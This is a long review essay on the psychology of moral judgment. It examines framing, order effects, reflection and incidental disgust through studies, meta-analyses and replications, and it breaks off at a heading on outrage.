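The size of the effect matters to the old dispute over moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who co-authored McDonald's paper, argues that framing effects undermine this view. If two equivalent descriptions lead a person to opposite verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, so the process behind them is unreliable. He concludes that people should not trust such judgments without independent confirmation.

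Demaree-Cotton replied that a framing effect can be real but too weak to matter. Few people think a justified belief needs a perfect source, since even eyesight is sometimes wrong. The relevant measure is the probability that a different description would have reversed the judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton collected thirty statistically significant framing effects and found that the percentages in the two groups differed by about 20 points on average. She concluded that about 80% of people would have given the same judgment under either description.

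McDonald and colleagues objected that Demaree-Cotton had left out many published studies, and that a difference between two groups is not the probability that the wording decides a randomly chosen person's judgment. They are right about the second point. Demaree-Cotton explicitly assumes that nobody's judgment shifts in the opposite direction to the overall trend. This makes the number of switchers as small as the data permit, so her 80% is the largest share of people who could be unaffected. In one of her cases, 65% of people thought it permissible to kill one person to save five when "you" were the one deciding, and 90% when it was "John". She counts 25% as affected, but the share could be as high as 45%.

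Her figure also has little to do with the disease problem. Nearly all the effects in her list come from changing the order of cases. Only four come from changing the wording, by replacing "you" with a named person such as Jim. She argues that this changes something morally relevant, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. She left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiment on the ground that participants reported what they would choose, not what they thought was morally right.

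McDonald's team excluded studies that asked only for a choice, yet they counted the disease problem, which asks people which programme they would "favor", as a moral judgment. If Demaree-Cotton is right to separate choices from moral judgments, most of the evidence for moral wording effects concerns something slightly different from moral judgment. But the distinction is not sharp, since someone choosing how many strangers will die is presumably considering what is right.

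If the sure programme is the right choice, 28% of students were wrong under one wording and 78% under the other, an average of 53%. If the gamble is right, the average is 47%. Both averages are above Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. A defender of intuition can answer that both programmes save the same number of people on average, so both choices may be acceptable. In that case the only error is to let the wording decide between them.

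Demaree-Cotton was also optimistic because framing effects outside morality tend to shrink or disappear when people already hold strong attitudes on the subject. Most moral experiments use strange dilemmas that participants have never considered, so they may overstate how easily wording changes an everyday moral conviction. But a judgment outside the laboratory may face several such influences at once. If three influences worked independently and each had a 20% chance of deciding the verdict, the chance that at least one would do so is 49%. She acknowledged this worry but knew of no research on how such influences combine.

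Someone who always gives the same verdict may still be unreliable, because they may always be wrong. Andow (2016) makes this point in *Reliable but not home free?* and adds that wording can weaken a judgment without reversing it. Suppose people rate their agreement with a moral claim from 1 to 6, and the average is 1.2 under one description and 2.5 under another. Most people disagree with the claim both times, but much less firmly the second time. The strength of a judgment matters in ethical arguments, where people often have to decide which of two conflicting intuitions to give up.

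### Whether the two wordings are equivalent

All these calculations assume that the two versions describe the same choice. Craig McKenzie, Shlomi Sher and other psychologists have questioned this. Logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because the speaker chose one over the other. Someone who calls a glass half empty has probably seen it full. Someone who reports the number of survivors may regard that number as good news, and someone who calls pulling a lever "killing" probably disapproves of it. On this view, a listener who responds to the wording is reasoning sensibly. McDonald and colleagues left the question open because it has to be answered case by case, and noted that the answer does not change the size of the effects they measured.

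In an experiment, however, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it gives no information about anyone's opinion. If McKenzie and Sher are right, responding to a speaker's choice of words is a good heuristic, like judging distance by blur, and the experiment creates conditions in which it fails. Their argument justifies using the heuristic, but it does not make people's answers to both wordings correct. Demaree-Cotton compares the choice between "kill" and "save" to hearing the trolley case in a Scottish accent, which obviously has no bearing on whether it is right to pull the lever.

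Another objection implies that people make no error here. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so on this reading the sure programme is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second. A person who wanted only to save as many lives as possible would then choose as the majorities did.

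Tversky and Kahneman told participants to treat the estimates as exact, which counts against this reading, but participants may have ignored the instruction. The psychologist David Mandel reported that the effect disappeared when he made clear that the numbers were exact, but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson found that it persisted even with the word "exactly". The "at least" reading may therefore explain part of the effect in the disease problem, though it is unclear how much.

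It cannot explain every effect of wording on choices about lives. In another problem from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. Yet they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman then described the second choice in two stages. There was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, in which case one programme would certainly lose 75 lives and the other would have an 80% chance of losing 100. If a different virus carried it, nobody would die.

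The overall probabilities were still 10% and 8%, but people now chose as they had when the loss of 75 lives was certain. They preferred the programme with an average of 8 deaths to the one with 7.5. Both descriptions were worded only in terms of lives lost and used the same numbers of deaths, so neither a switch from lives saved to lives lost nor a reading of "75" as "at least 75" explains the change. Tversky and Kahneman gave no percentages for these answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

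## Experiments on order, and whether the effects survive reflection

Moral verdicts also depend on which case people judge first. Fewer people approve of throwing the switch if they have just judged the footbridge case. The switch case has the same wording in either position, so the change can't come from two descriptions conveying different information.

In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants accepted throwing the switch when that case came first, and 78% did when the footbridge case came first. Order hardly affected the footbridge case, where 46% accepted the push in one order and 48% in the other. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) reports the same one-sided pattern in a reanalysis of Petrinovich and O'Neill's data. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that case came first and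 1.5 when it followed two other cases. In those cases, the only way to save five dying people was to kill a healthy one, by a fatal brain scan or by removing his organs. Agreement with those two killings was about the same in both orders.

Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to produce a larger effect. They expected a verdict to carry over more readily between similar cases, so they put three intermediate cases between the push and the switch. In every case a runaway train was about to kill three railway workers, and an employee could save them by causing one stranger's death. Twenty-five people judged the series starting with the push, and 25 started with the switch. Another hundred students judged one case each. Everyone rated from 1 to 6 whether the employee should act.

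| Case | Average rating, judged alone | Series starting with the switch | Series starting with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with the switch gave ratings close to those of people who judged one case alone. Starting with the push lowered every rating except the push's own. About seven in ten people agreed with throwing the switch when it came first, and about three in ten when it came last. That difference is about d = 0.95, though with 25 people in each group the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5.

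People's rejection usually carried over from one case to the next, but their approval usually did not. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 also rejected the switch at the end. Of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, only 6 approved of the push at the end.

An experiment with 50 people could easily miss a weak influence in the other direction. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported answers from about 1,400 academics, who rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Throwing the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed the push or a similar case in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor (d = 0.62). The push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 after the switch (d = 0.18).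 Judging the switch first does seem to soften people's view of the push, but this effect is less than a third as large as the reverse one.

### Why the influence runs mostly one way

Petrinovich and O'Neill thought that the strength of a person's first answer carried over to later ones. If so, strong approval should raise later ratings as much as strong disapproval lowers them, but it does not. Wiegmann and colleagues proposed that people carry their first judgment over to the next case when that judgment is strongly negative, they would normally judge the next case less harshly, and the two cases seem alike in morally relevant ways.

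They offered two possible reasons why disapproval transfers and approval does not. One is that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. A parent who forbids a child to play with knives can say why, but nobody explains why the child is allowed to breathe. Someone who rejects the push may therefore adopt a principle, such as "one must not kill an innocent person", and then notice that it also forbids throwing the switch. Someone who approves of the switch may never look for a principle, and so has none to apply to the push.

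The other possible reason, from Lanteri and colleagues, is that pushing a man provokes a strong emotion that reasoning cannot shift, while the switch provokes a weaker one, so the verdict is easier to change. Wiegmann's team measured neither emotions nor reasons, and presented both explanations as speculation. They also did not vary the similarity of the cases within one experiment. The swing of roughly 40 percentage points in their study is larger than the 16 points in Lanteri's, but the two studies used different questions and participants.

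Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, explains the order effect partly by a wish for consistency. On this account, people who have just condemned the push see that the switch case resembles it, and condemn that too. In the 2015 experiment, 45% of people gave the two acts the same rating when the push came first, but only 24% did when the switch came first. A wish for consistency cannot explain this difference by itself, because people can be consistent by approving of both acts or by condemning both. It would do so if people were also more reluctant to give up their disapproval of the push than their approval of the switch.

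On another view, associated with Horne and Livengood, people learn from the first case. Someone who has thought about the push may realise that saving more lives does not always justify a killing, and may sensibly apply this to the switch. Changing their verdict would then not be an error, just as it is not an error for a juror to change their mind after hearing another witness.

But two jurors who reason well and hear the same witnesses should reach the same opinion, whatever order the witnesses appear in. Most order experiments cannot test this for moral cases, because they compare an answer given before the second case with an answer given after it. Wiegmann and colleagues also prevented participants from changing earlier ratings. Someone who approved of the switch and then condemned the push might have wanted to condemn the switch as well. A better test of the learning account would let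 participants revise their answers after seeing all the cases.

### Thinking for longer

In a 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection reduces the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they would respond if the case were different or differently described. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, twice that of the other participants.

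The order effect was no smaller in the group that reflected, although the experiment had at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small reduction. Reflection did make people more likely to distinguish the two cases, whichever they saw first. In the group that reflected, 39% rated the cases alike, compared with 54% of the others.

Years of earlier thought did not reduce order effects either. Philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem, had expertise in it or had a settled opinion about it showed effects at least as large as other philosophers did. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. This comparison included only 99 people and was one of many that Schwitzgebel and Cushman made, so it is weak evidence that specialists are more affected than others, but it gives no sign that they are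 less affected.

The participants also chose between programmes in two disasters, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. In the first disaster they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned lives saved, and 79% when it mentioned deaths. Reflection did not reduce this effect. In the second disaster, people's answers moved towards those that others gave under the opposite wording, as if the first answer had served as an anchor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against the suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If the phrase meant that in the first question, it should have meant the same in the second.

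People can also reflect by looking for a principle that accounts for their verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012) tested whether the order of the cases influences which principle philosophers accept. At the end of the questionnaire, they asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that Mikhail's distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect matters morally. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push case first.

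The experiment also included a pair of cases about moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one causes harm. When the order of both pairs encouraged philosophers to treat similar cases differently, 70% accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged them to treat similar cases alike. Every philosopher had seen all the cases by then, so learning does not easily explain the difference. Schwitzgebel thought that some philosophers chose a principle to fit verdicts that the order had already influenced.

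The 2015 experiment did not replicate this effect. Among philosophers, 59% of those who saw the switch first supported the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. But only 66 philosophers were both in the condition most like the original and unaware of the earlier research, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke. There is therefore much better evidence that order affects verdicts than that it affects principles.

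Order may also matter outside experiments. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that it shaped his colleagues' views on a variant of the switch case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Philosophers commonly accept diverting the trolley here, but they usually learn about this variant alongside the ordinary switch case. Otsuka gave students a footbridge case and then a looping case before they had seen the switch case, and most of those who gave an opinion rejected both killings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which a paper presented the cases and its conclusion.

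The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to people who know they are the same length. The delay experiment did not fully test whether order effects persist in the same way, because participants never learned that the order had affected their own answers. A reader of Schwitzgebel's 2012 article suggested telling philosophers about the effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this could plausibly weaken the effect, but could also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent.

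### Load, deadlines and lost sleep

Other experiments have changed how well people can think while they judge a dilemma. Many test Joshua Greene's theory that people condemn acts like the push quickly and automatically, and need slower, effortful thought to approve of them as a way to save more lives. If he is right, distracted or hurried people should be less willing to sacrifice one person for several, and people who think carefully should be more willing.

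A meta-analysis published in 2024 combined 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. Some participants memorised a pattern of dots while judging the dilemmas, and some went without sleep or performed a stressful task first. Others had a time limit, had to wait before answering or were told to think carefully. The pooled effect was 0.06 in the direction Greene's theory predicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12, on a scale nearly identical to d. It was just short of statistical significance. If people were evenly split on a question, an effect of that size would change fewer than three answers in a hundred.

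Even this estimate may be too high, because few small published studies contradicted the theory. Adding imaginary studies to correct for the shortage, as McDonald and colleagues did for wording effects, changed the estimate to −0.02. Another correction gave −0.11, which would mean that thinking makes people slightly less willing to sacrifice someone, but this method tends to overcorrect. Studies that used only dilemmas like the footbridge case, which Greene considers the best test, had a pooled effect of 0.03.

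A weak manipulation would also produce a result near zero. Memorising dots may not stop people from thinking about a killing, and many of the studies did not check whether their manipulation had worked. Those that checked and reported success had a pooled effect of 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21, so reflection may have a small effect when the manipulation succeeds. The 2015 delay experiment is among the 68, so it is not independent of the pooled result.

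If disapproval of the push were a hasty reaction that people abandon when they think, these studies should have found a larger effect. Their result is consistent with the disapproval being a moral illusion that survives reflection, but equally consistent with its being a sound conviction. The meta-analysis also covers only how many people approve of a sacrifice, not whether thinking makes them less sensitive to order or wording, which the delay experiment tested.

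### Verdicts and appearances

If the process that makes the push seem wrong is encapsulated, the push should still seem wrong to someone who has come to believe it is right. The experiments on order, wording and reflection recorded verdicts, as ratings or choices, and a verdict combines how an act seems to someone with what they have decided to think about it.

A verdict may therefore stay the same after reflection for several reasons. The act may still seem wrong although the person has reason to reject that appearance, or they may never have had such a reason. The act may even no longer seem wrong to them, but they stand by their earlier answer. A changed verdict is no easier to interpret, because someone who approves of the push after reflection may still feel that it is wrong.

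Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed both wordings to the same people, which makes it possible to identify who gives conflicting verdicts. Wording still affects verdicts in such experiments, but people who contradict themselves may not have noticed, and people who answer consistently may still have the impression they overruled.

Order effects alone are not evidence against encapsulation. After watching a waterfall for a minute, people see the rocks beside it drift upwards, although they know that the rocks are not moving. Considering the footbridge case first might make the switch seem worse in a similar way. But if people condemn the switch because they remember condemning the push and want to be consistent, they are using knowledge that an encapsulated process could not use. We cannot tell which of these happened from a rating of 4.2 instead of 3.2.

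To separate them, an experimenter could explain the order effect to participants, confirm that they accept it, and then ask how wrong each act seems and, separately, how wrong they believe it is. If encapsulation is correct, the order should still influence the first answer after it stops influencing the second. Participants might find it hard to keep the two questions apart, and the experimenter would have to rely on their reports of how things seem, with no equivalent of having them adjust a line until it looks equal to another.

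The verdict on the push barely depends on order, but no agreed benchmark shows that it is wrong. The less stable verdict, on the switch, is the one that can be shown to be unreliable. It depends on order, which almost everyone considers morally irrelevant, so the process behind it must sometimes go wrong. But the experiments do not show whether people judge the switch better before or after thinking about the push.

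### Stable intuitions that conflict

The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, disputes the idea that small influences easily change people's intuitions. He had expected experiments to show that intuitions vary greatly between groups and situations, and he admits he cannot explain why they mostly do not. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery, in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2023), called an earlier version of his account seriously mistaken. Knobe replied in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that the studies they cite find differences between groups but also surprising similarity. This dispute over whether people from different backgrounds share intuitions does not settle how far one person's verdicts depend on the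 order of the cases.

Knobe does not claim that stable intuitions are correct. He reanalysed a large cross-cultural survey that asked whether people could have free will in a universe where earlier causes determine everything. Of the participants, 47% said yes and 53% said no, so about half must be wrong whichever answer is right. This would be true even if every culture split in the same proportions. A person can also firmly hold several intuitions that cannot all be true.

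Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, applies this to the disease problem. Psychologists once grouped wording effects with reports that holding a hot coffee or seeing a picture of dollar bills could change a person's whole way of thinking. The wording effects have held up, but those reports have largely failed to replicate. Knobe concludes that wording does not make judgments unstable. Like Kahneman and Tversky's puzzled participants, he favours the safe programme in one version and the gamble in the other, yet feels that both versions must have the same answer. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows about it. Because he describes how the options seem to him, his report is closer than a verdict would be to the evidence needed to show encapsulation, but it comes from one philosopher who knows the problem well.

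The same account could explain the order effect without any change in people's intuitions. Suppose someone feels that throwing the switch is acceptable, that pushing the man is wrong, and that the two cases are too similar to deserve opposite verdicts. If they judge the push first, they condemn it, and can then condemn the switch as well to keep their verdicts consistent. If they judge the switch first, they approve of it, but still condemn the push because their feeling against pushing is stronger than their sense that the cases are alike.

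Knobe's comparison with an illusion is weaker for the trolley cases, where no arithmetic supports the feeling that the push and the switch deserve the same verdict. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect will think that feeling is the mistaken one.

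## Experiments on disgust unrelated to the case being judged

Psychologists call disgust at something unrelated to the case being judged, such as a bad smell in the room, incidental disgust. Unlike wording and order, its source is not even part of how the case is presented. Between 2005 and 2011, several experiments seemed to show that incidental disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. This would be an unusually clear moral error, because hardly anyone disputes that such disgust should not affect the judgment. People who disagree about the footbridge case can still agree that a theft does not become worse because someone read about it at a dirty desk.

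### Hypnosis, bad smells and bitter drinks

In the first of these experiments, reported in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) gave easily hypnotised people the suggestion that they would feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read one ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then rated how wrong the acts in various stories were, such as a man cooking and eating his dead dog or a politician condemning corruption while accepting bribes. Half the stories contained the participant's word, and people rated the acts in those stories as more wrong.

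A second experiment added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, arranges discussions and tries to choose topics that will interest both professors and students. People who read their word in this story rated Dan's conduct as more wrong than others did, and some explained that he seemed to be up to something. The average rating was still close to the innocent end of the scale, so the word seems to have made people slightly suspicious of Dan but led few to condemn him.

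In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall, with Haidt and two other colleagues, tried other sources of disgust. Some participants rated misdeeds in a room sprayed with a novelty "fart spray" and judged them more severely than people in an unsprayed room. Other participants sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy public toilet for his drugs. In these three experiments, only people who said they paid close attention to their bodily sensations judged more severely.

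In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported in *Gustatory Disgust Influences Moral Judgment* that people who had drunk a bitter herbal tonic judged misdeeds much more harshly than people who had drunk water or fruit punch. The difference was larger among conservatives than among liberals, though the study included only 19 conservatives.

These results mattered to psychologists because they bore on a long dispute over where moral judgments come from. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory dominated the field until the 1990s, thought people reach them mainly by reasoning. Haidt argued in 2001 that a quick feeling usually produces the judgment and people look for reasons afterwards. This is hard to test with anger, because people usually become angry after deciding that someone has done wrong. Rotting food and excrement disgust people without any wrongdoing, so experimenters can produce disgust first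 and see whether condemnation follows.

The usual explanation of the results is a form of attribute substitution. *Scents of right and wrong*, a 2026 study of odours in adults and preschoolers, describes the idea that people sometimes mistake a feeling they already have for a reaction to what they are judging, especially if they have not noticed its source. When asked how wrong an act is, they would then partly be reporting how unpleasant they feel.

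### The pooled estimate

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, converted the results of these experiments to a common scale. Their figures cover only stories that contain some wrongdoing, so they exclude the story about Dan.

| Source of disgust | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotic word, first experiment | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnotic word, second experiment | 63 | 0.25 |
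| Bad smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Dirty desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Memory of a disgusting event | 69 | 0.04 |
| Film scene | 133 | 0.27 |
| Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

The samples were small and the effects varied widely. In the dirty-desk experiment, if half the 43 participants counted as attentive to their bodies, the reported effect came from about ten such people at each desk. In the comparison of the bitter drink with water, plausible true effects range from about 0.4 to 1.8.

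Landy and Goodwin collected every experiment they could find that had induced incidental disgust before or during a moral judgment. They wrote to researchers and posted on professional mailing lists to obtain unpublished work, and found 50 studies of whether disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. The pooled effect was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. On a question that splits opinion evenly, an effect of that size would change about five answers in a hundred. Three of the studies measured whether people rejected unfair offers in a bargaining game, and two of those had the largest effects in the collection. Excluding all three lowered the estimate to 0.08.

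The 31 published studies had an average effect of 0.17, and the 19 unpublished ones 0.03. Among the published studies, small ones tended to report larger effects, so Landy and Goodwin corrected for publication bias with trim-and-fill. This method added ten studies estimated to be missing and reduced the published estimate to −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

They used a version of trim-and-fill that usually adds more studies than the standard one, so −0.01 may be too low. But the unpublished studies also gave a low figure without any correction. Weak methods do not easily explain the low figures, since the great majority of researchers checked that their participants felt disgusted.

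Landy and Goodwin calculated that an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. The largest of the founding experiments had 133 people in total. An experiment with 43 people reaches statistical significance only if the observed effect is about 0.6 or larger, more than five times the pooled estimate.

Disgust also made people judge innocent acts slightly more harshly, as in the story about Dan. The average effect was 0.21 across 13 studies, but the seven unpublished ones averaged 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

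### Why 0.11 may be too high

Landy and Goodwin call their estimate an upper bound because many of the methods could provoke disapproval as well as disgust. Viewers of the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the drug addict. A participant at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. More generally, the experimenters exposed people to unpleasant things on purpose, usually without warning, and some participants may have felt slightly wronged. Someone who disapproves of one person may judge the next one more harshly, whether or not they feel disgusted.

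Other unpleasant experiences can have similar effects. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences while holding a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those in the ice water group gave the most severe judgments. In a second experiment, people touching the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for violations of purity, such as sexual taboos, than for other offences, while those touching ice water recommended harsher punishment for the other offences. This suggests that disgust may have a special connection with purity, but Landy and Goodwin found no such pattern across their collection of studies. The average effect was 0.10 for violations of purity and 0.11 for other offences.

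### Taste, smell and Schnall's reply

Experiments that used tastes or smells had a larger average effect (0.37) than those that used images, films and other visual methods (0.13) or imagined experiences (about zero). Two theories of disgust predict something like this. According to one, disgust grew out of the reflex that makes animals spit out bitter and possibly poisonous food. According to the other, disgust evolved to help people avoid infection, and smell and touch may be especially good at triggering disgust.

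But the figure of 0.37 combines eight estimates, which appear to come from only four experiments. Two of these are founding experiments, which used a bitter drink and fart spray and found effects of 1.16 and 0.75. The other two also used bad smells, and found effects of 0.10 and −0.04. The case that tastes and smells have an especially strong effect therefore depended heavily on the two founding results, which most needed repeating.

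Schnall and her colleagues replied to the meta-analysis in 2015. They argued that tastes are an especially powerful source of disgust, and that the effect is stronger in people who do not realise that the disgust and the judgments are connected. They had also long held that the effect depends on how much attention people pay to their bodies. If they are right, an average over all kinds of people and methods could hide a real effect in some of them.

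These suggestions are reasonable, but they can also be used to explain away evidence against the theory. In a pilot for the 2008 experiments, participants put an arm into a disgusting gooey substance and judged no more harshly afterwards. Schnall's team suggested that the goo was such an obvious source of disgust that people discounted the feeling. Landy and Goodwin object that this could explain almost any failed experiment unless researchers specify beforehand how much disgust is too much. They also point out that a horrible drink is about as noticeable as a bad smell.

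### Repeating the experiments

In 2008 Schnall and two other colleagues reported that people who washed their hands after a disgusting film judged misdeeds less harshly than people who did not. The sample was 43 people and the effect was 0.85. In 2014 Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the experiment with 126 people, which gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect that large, and found an effect of −0.02. In 2016 Johnson and a larger team tested whether disgust has more influence on people who pay attention to their bodily sensations, and found no evidence that it does.

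Nobody seems to have repeated the hypnosis experiments exactly. In the closest attempt, David and Olatunji (2011) trained 61 people to associate the word "part" with disgusting things. The participants rated misdeeds no differently when the word appeared in the story.

The bitter-drink experiment has been tested the most thoroughly. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, combined eleven replications by teams at eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. Each team registered its plan before collecting data. The original researchers supplied their stories, and participants drank Swedish Bitters, fruit punch or water as if drinking a shot, then rated the wrongness of six acts from 0 to 100.

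People found the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the punch and 1.4 for water. Yet the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The difference between bitters and water was about d = 0.12, compared with 1.09 in the original experiment. An analysis that adjusted for political views and differences between the studies put the difference at 3.3 points, which was statistically significant. But people who drank punch judged at least as harshly as people who drank bitters, so disgust is unlikely to be the reason. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might explain the difference from water.

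They also found no evidence that conservatives were more affected. This result is weaker because only 162 participants were conservative, though that is more than eight times as many as in the original study.

One finding gives Schnall's side some support. Ghelfi and colleagues asked participants in eight of the studies what they thought the experiment was about. Among those who had no idea, the average rating was 72.4 after bitters and 67.9 after water, a significant difference. Among those who had at least partly guessed, the bitters group judged slightly less harshly than the water group. However, unsuspecting people who drank punch averaged 72.2, almost the same as those who drank bitters. The comparison with water is also not entirely fair. About 61% of the bitters group guessed something about the purpose, compared with 39% of the water group, so the unsuspecting people in the two groups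 may have differed in ways unrelated to their drinks.

The six stories measure severity imprecisely, since people who condemn one act strongly are often lenient about another. The scale's reliability was about 0.5 out of a possible 1, which makes any real effect look roughly 30% smaller. Correcting for this would raise the gap between bitters and water from about 0.12 to 0.17. The original experiment used the same stories, so imprecision cannot explain why its effect was so much larger.

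### Disgust-prone people and disgusting acts

Two other claims about disgust and morality have better support, and writers often cite the evidence for them as if it showed that a passing feeling changes moral judgments.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral cases more severely. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) pooled 512 estimates from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between proneness to disgust and condemnation. This correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's severity. Landy and Goodwin calculated that induced disgust accounts for about 0.3%, even without correcting for publication bias.

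A lasting difference between people in how easily they feel disgust does not show how a momentary feeling of disgust affects one person. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* makes this point about emotions generally. The causation may run the other way. Landy and Goodwin note that people often encounter dog mess or body odour because someone else has broken a social rule, so a person who notices and resents such lapses may feel disgusted more often. Conservatives also tend to be more easily disgusted and, in some circumstances, more punitive, so political outlook could produce some of the correlation.

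The second claim is that wrongdoing itself disgusts people. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) pooled 78 published studies and found an effect of 0.55. Results were similar whether researchers measured disgust by facial expressions and other bodily reactions, by behaviour such as washing, or by what people reported feeling. This counts against the suspicion that people merely call anything they condemn "disgusting".

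Some of the disgust may still come from features of the acts other than their immorality. Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, asked people about 40 scenarios and found that immoral acts mainly provoked anger. After they controlled for anger, the correlation between disgust and immorality fell to 0.22. In a second study, scenarios that involved possible sources of infection, such as blood or semen, disgusted people, while other immoral acts rarely did. In any case, disgust that results from judging an act wrong is not evidence that disgust causes such judgments.

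Salvo and colleagues also estimated how much disgust increases moral severity. Their figure of 0.40 seems to contradict Landy and Goodwin, but it combines experiments that induced disgust with studies of disgust-prone people. On their own, the 61 studies of induced disgust averaged 0.30, and those in which people cleaned themselves or saw reminders of cleanliness or dirt averaged zero. The measures of severity included political attitudes, religious belief and trust in others as well as judgments of wrongdoing.

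The 2025 analysis also left out unpublished studies, which had shown almost no effect ten years earlier. It includes the original bitter-drink experiment but not the eleven repeats or Johnson's 2016 study, although its search ran until October 2021. Its tests for publication bias found little sign of it. Even so, its estimate of 0.30 for the effect of incidental disgust is less trustworthy than Landy and Goodwin's 0.11 or the near-zero difference between bitters and punch.

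*What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) treats the influence of incidental disgust on moral judgment as a continuing debate and proposes several ways to reconcile the findings. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether the effects of incidental disgust can be replicated, or whether other emotions such as anger have the same effects. It studies disgust at the person whose conduct is being judged, which could bias a verdict even if a smell in the room does not.

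### Whether incidental disgust creates a moral illusion

Incidental disgust has an agreed benchmark, which most proposed moral illusions lack, but it does not have a reliable effect. The Müller-Lyer illusion can be demonstrated with a single viewer. In a sample of more than a thousand people, however, drinking bitters changed the average rating by only about two points in a hundred compared with drinking water, and not at all compared with drinking punch.

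Even if Schnall is right that the effect is real in people who do not notice the connection, it would be a poor example of an illusion. On her account, people condemn more harshly because they mistake the source of their feeling, and the influence fades once they recognise that source, whereas an illusion would persist.

The effect may not hold everywhere either. Salvo and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 in studies from Western countries and 0.06 in studies from East Asia, although these figures also include the studies of disgust-prone people.

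For anyone training a model on human judgments, a smell in one judge's room is a minor worry in any case, because its effect is temporary, few other judges share it, and averaging removes most of its influence. Proneness to disgust is a greater concern because it lasts and may differ between judges.

The experiments with smells and drinks were designed to study disgust unrelated to the act being judged, so they cannot show whether disgust at the act itself is a mistake. Someone who finds human cloning repugnant, for example, may feel that way whenever they consider it, even after losing an argument about it.

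## Studies of outrage, betrayal, omission and neglected probability

Disgust at a smell or a drink has little or no effect on moral judgments. Reactions to the case itself have much stronger effects. People become angry at a wrongdoer, feel betrayed by something they trusted, hesitate to cause harm by acting, and dread a vivid outcome however unlikely. Sunstein used the first three as examples of moral heuristics. They are harder to classify as errors than a reaction to a smell, because anger at a wrong or a sense of betrayal may respond to something that matters morally.

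### Shared outrage and erratic awards

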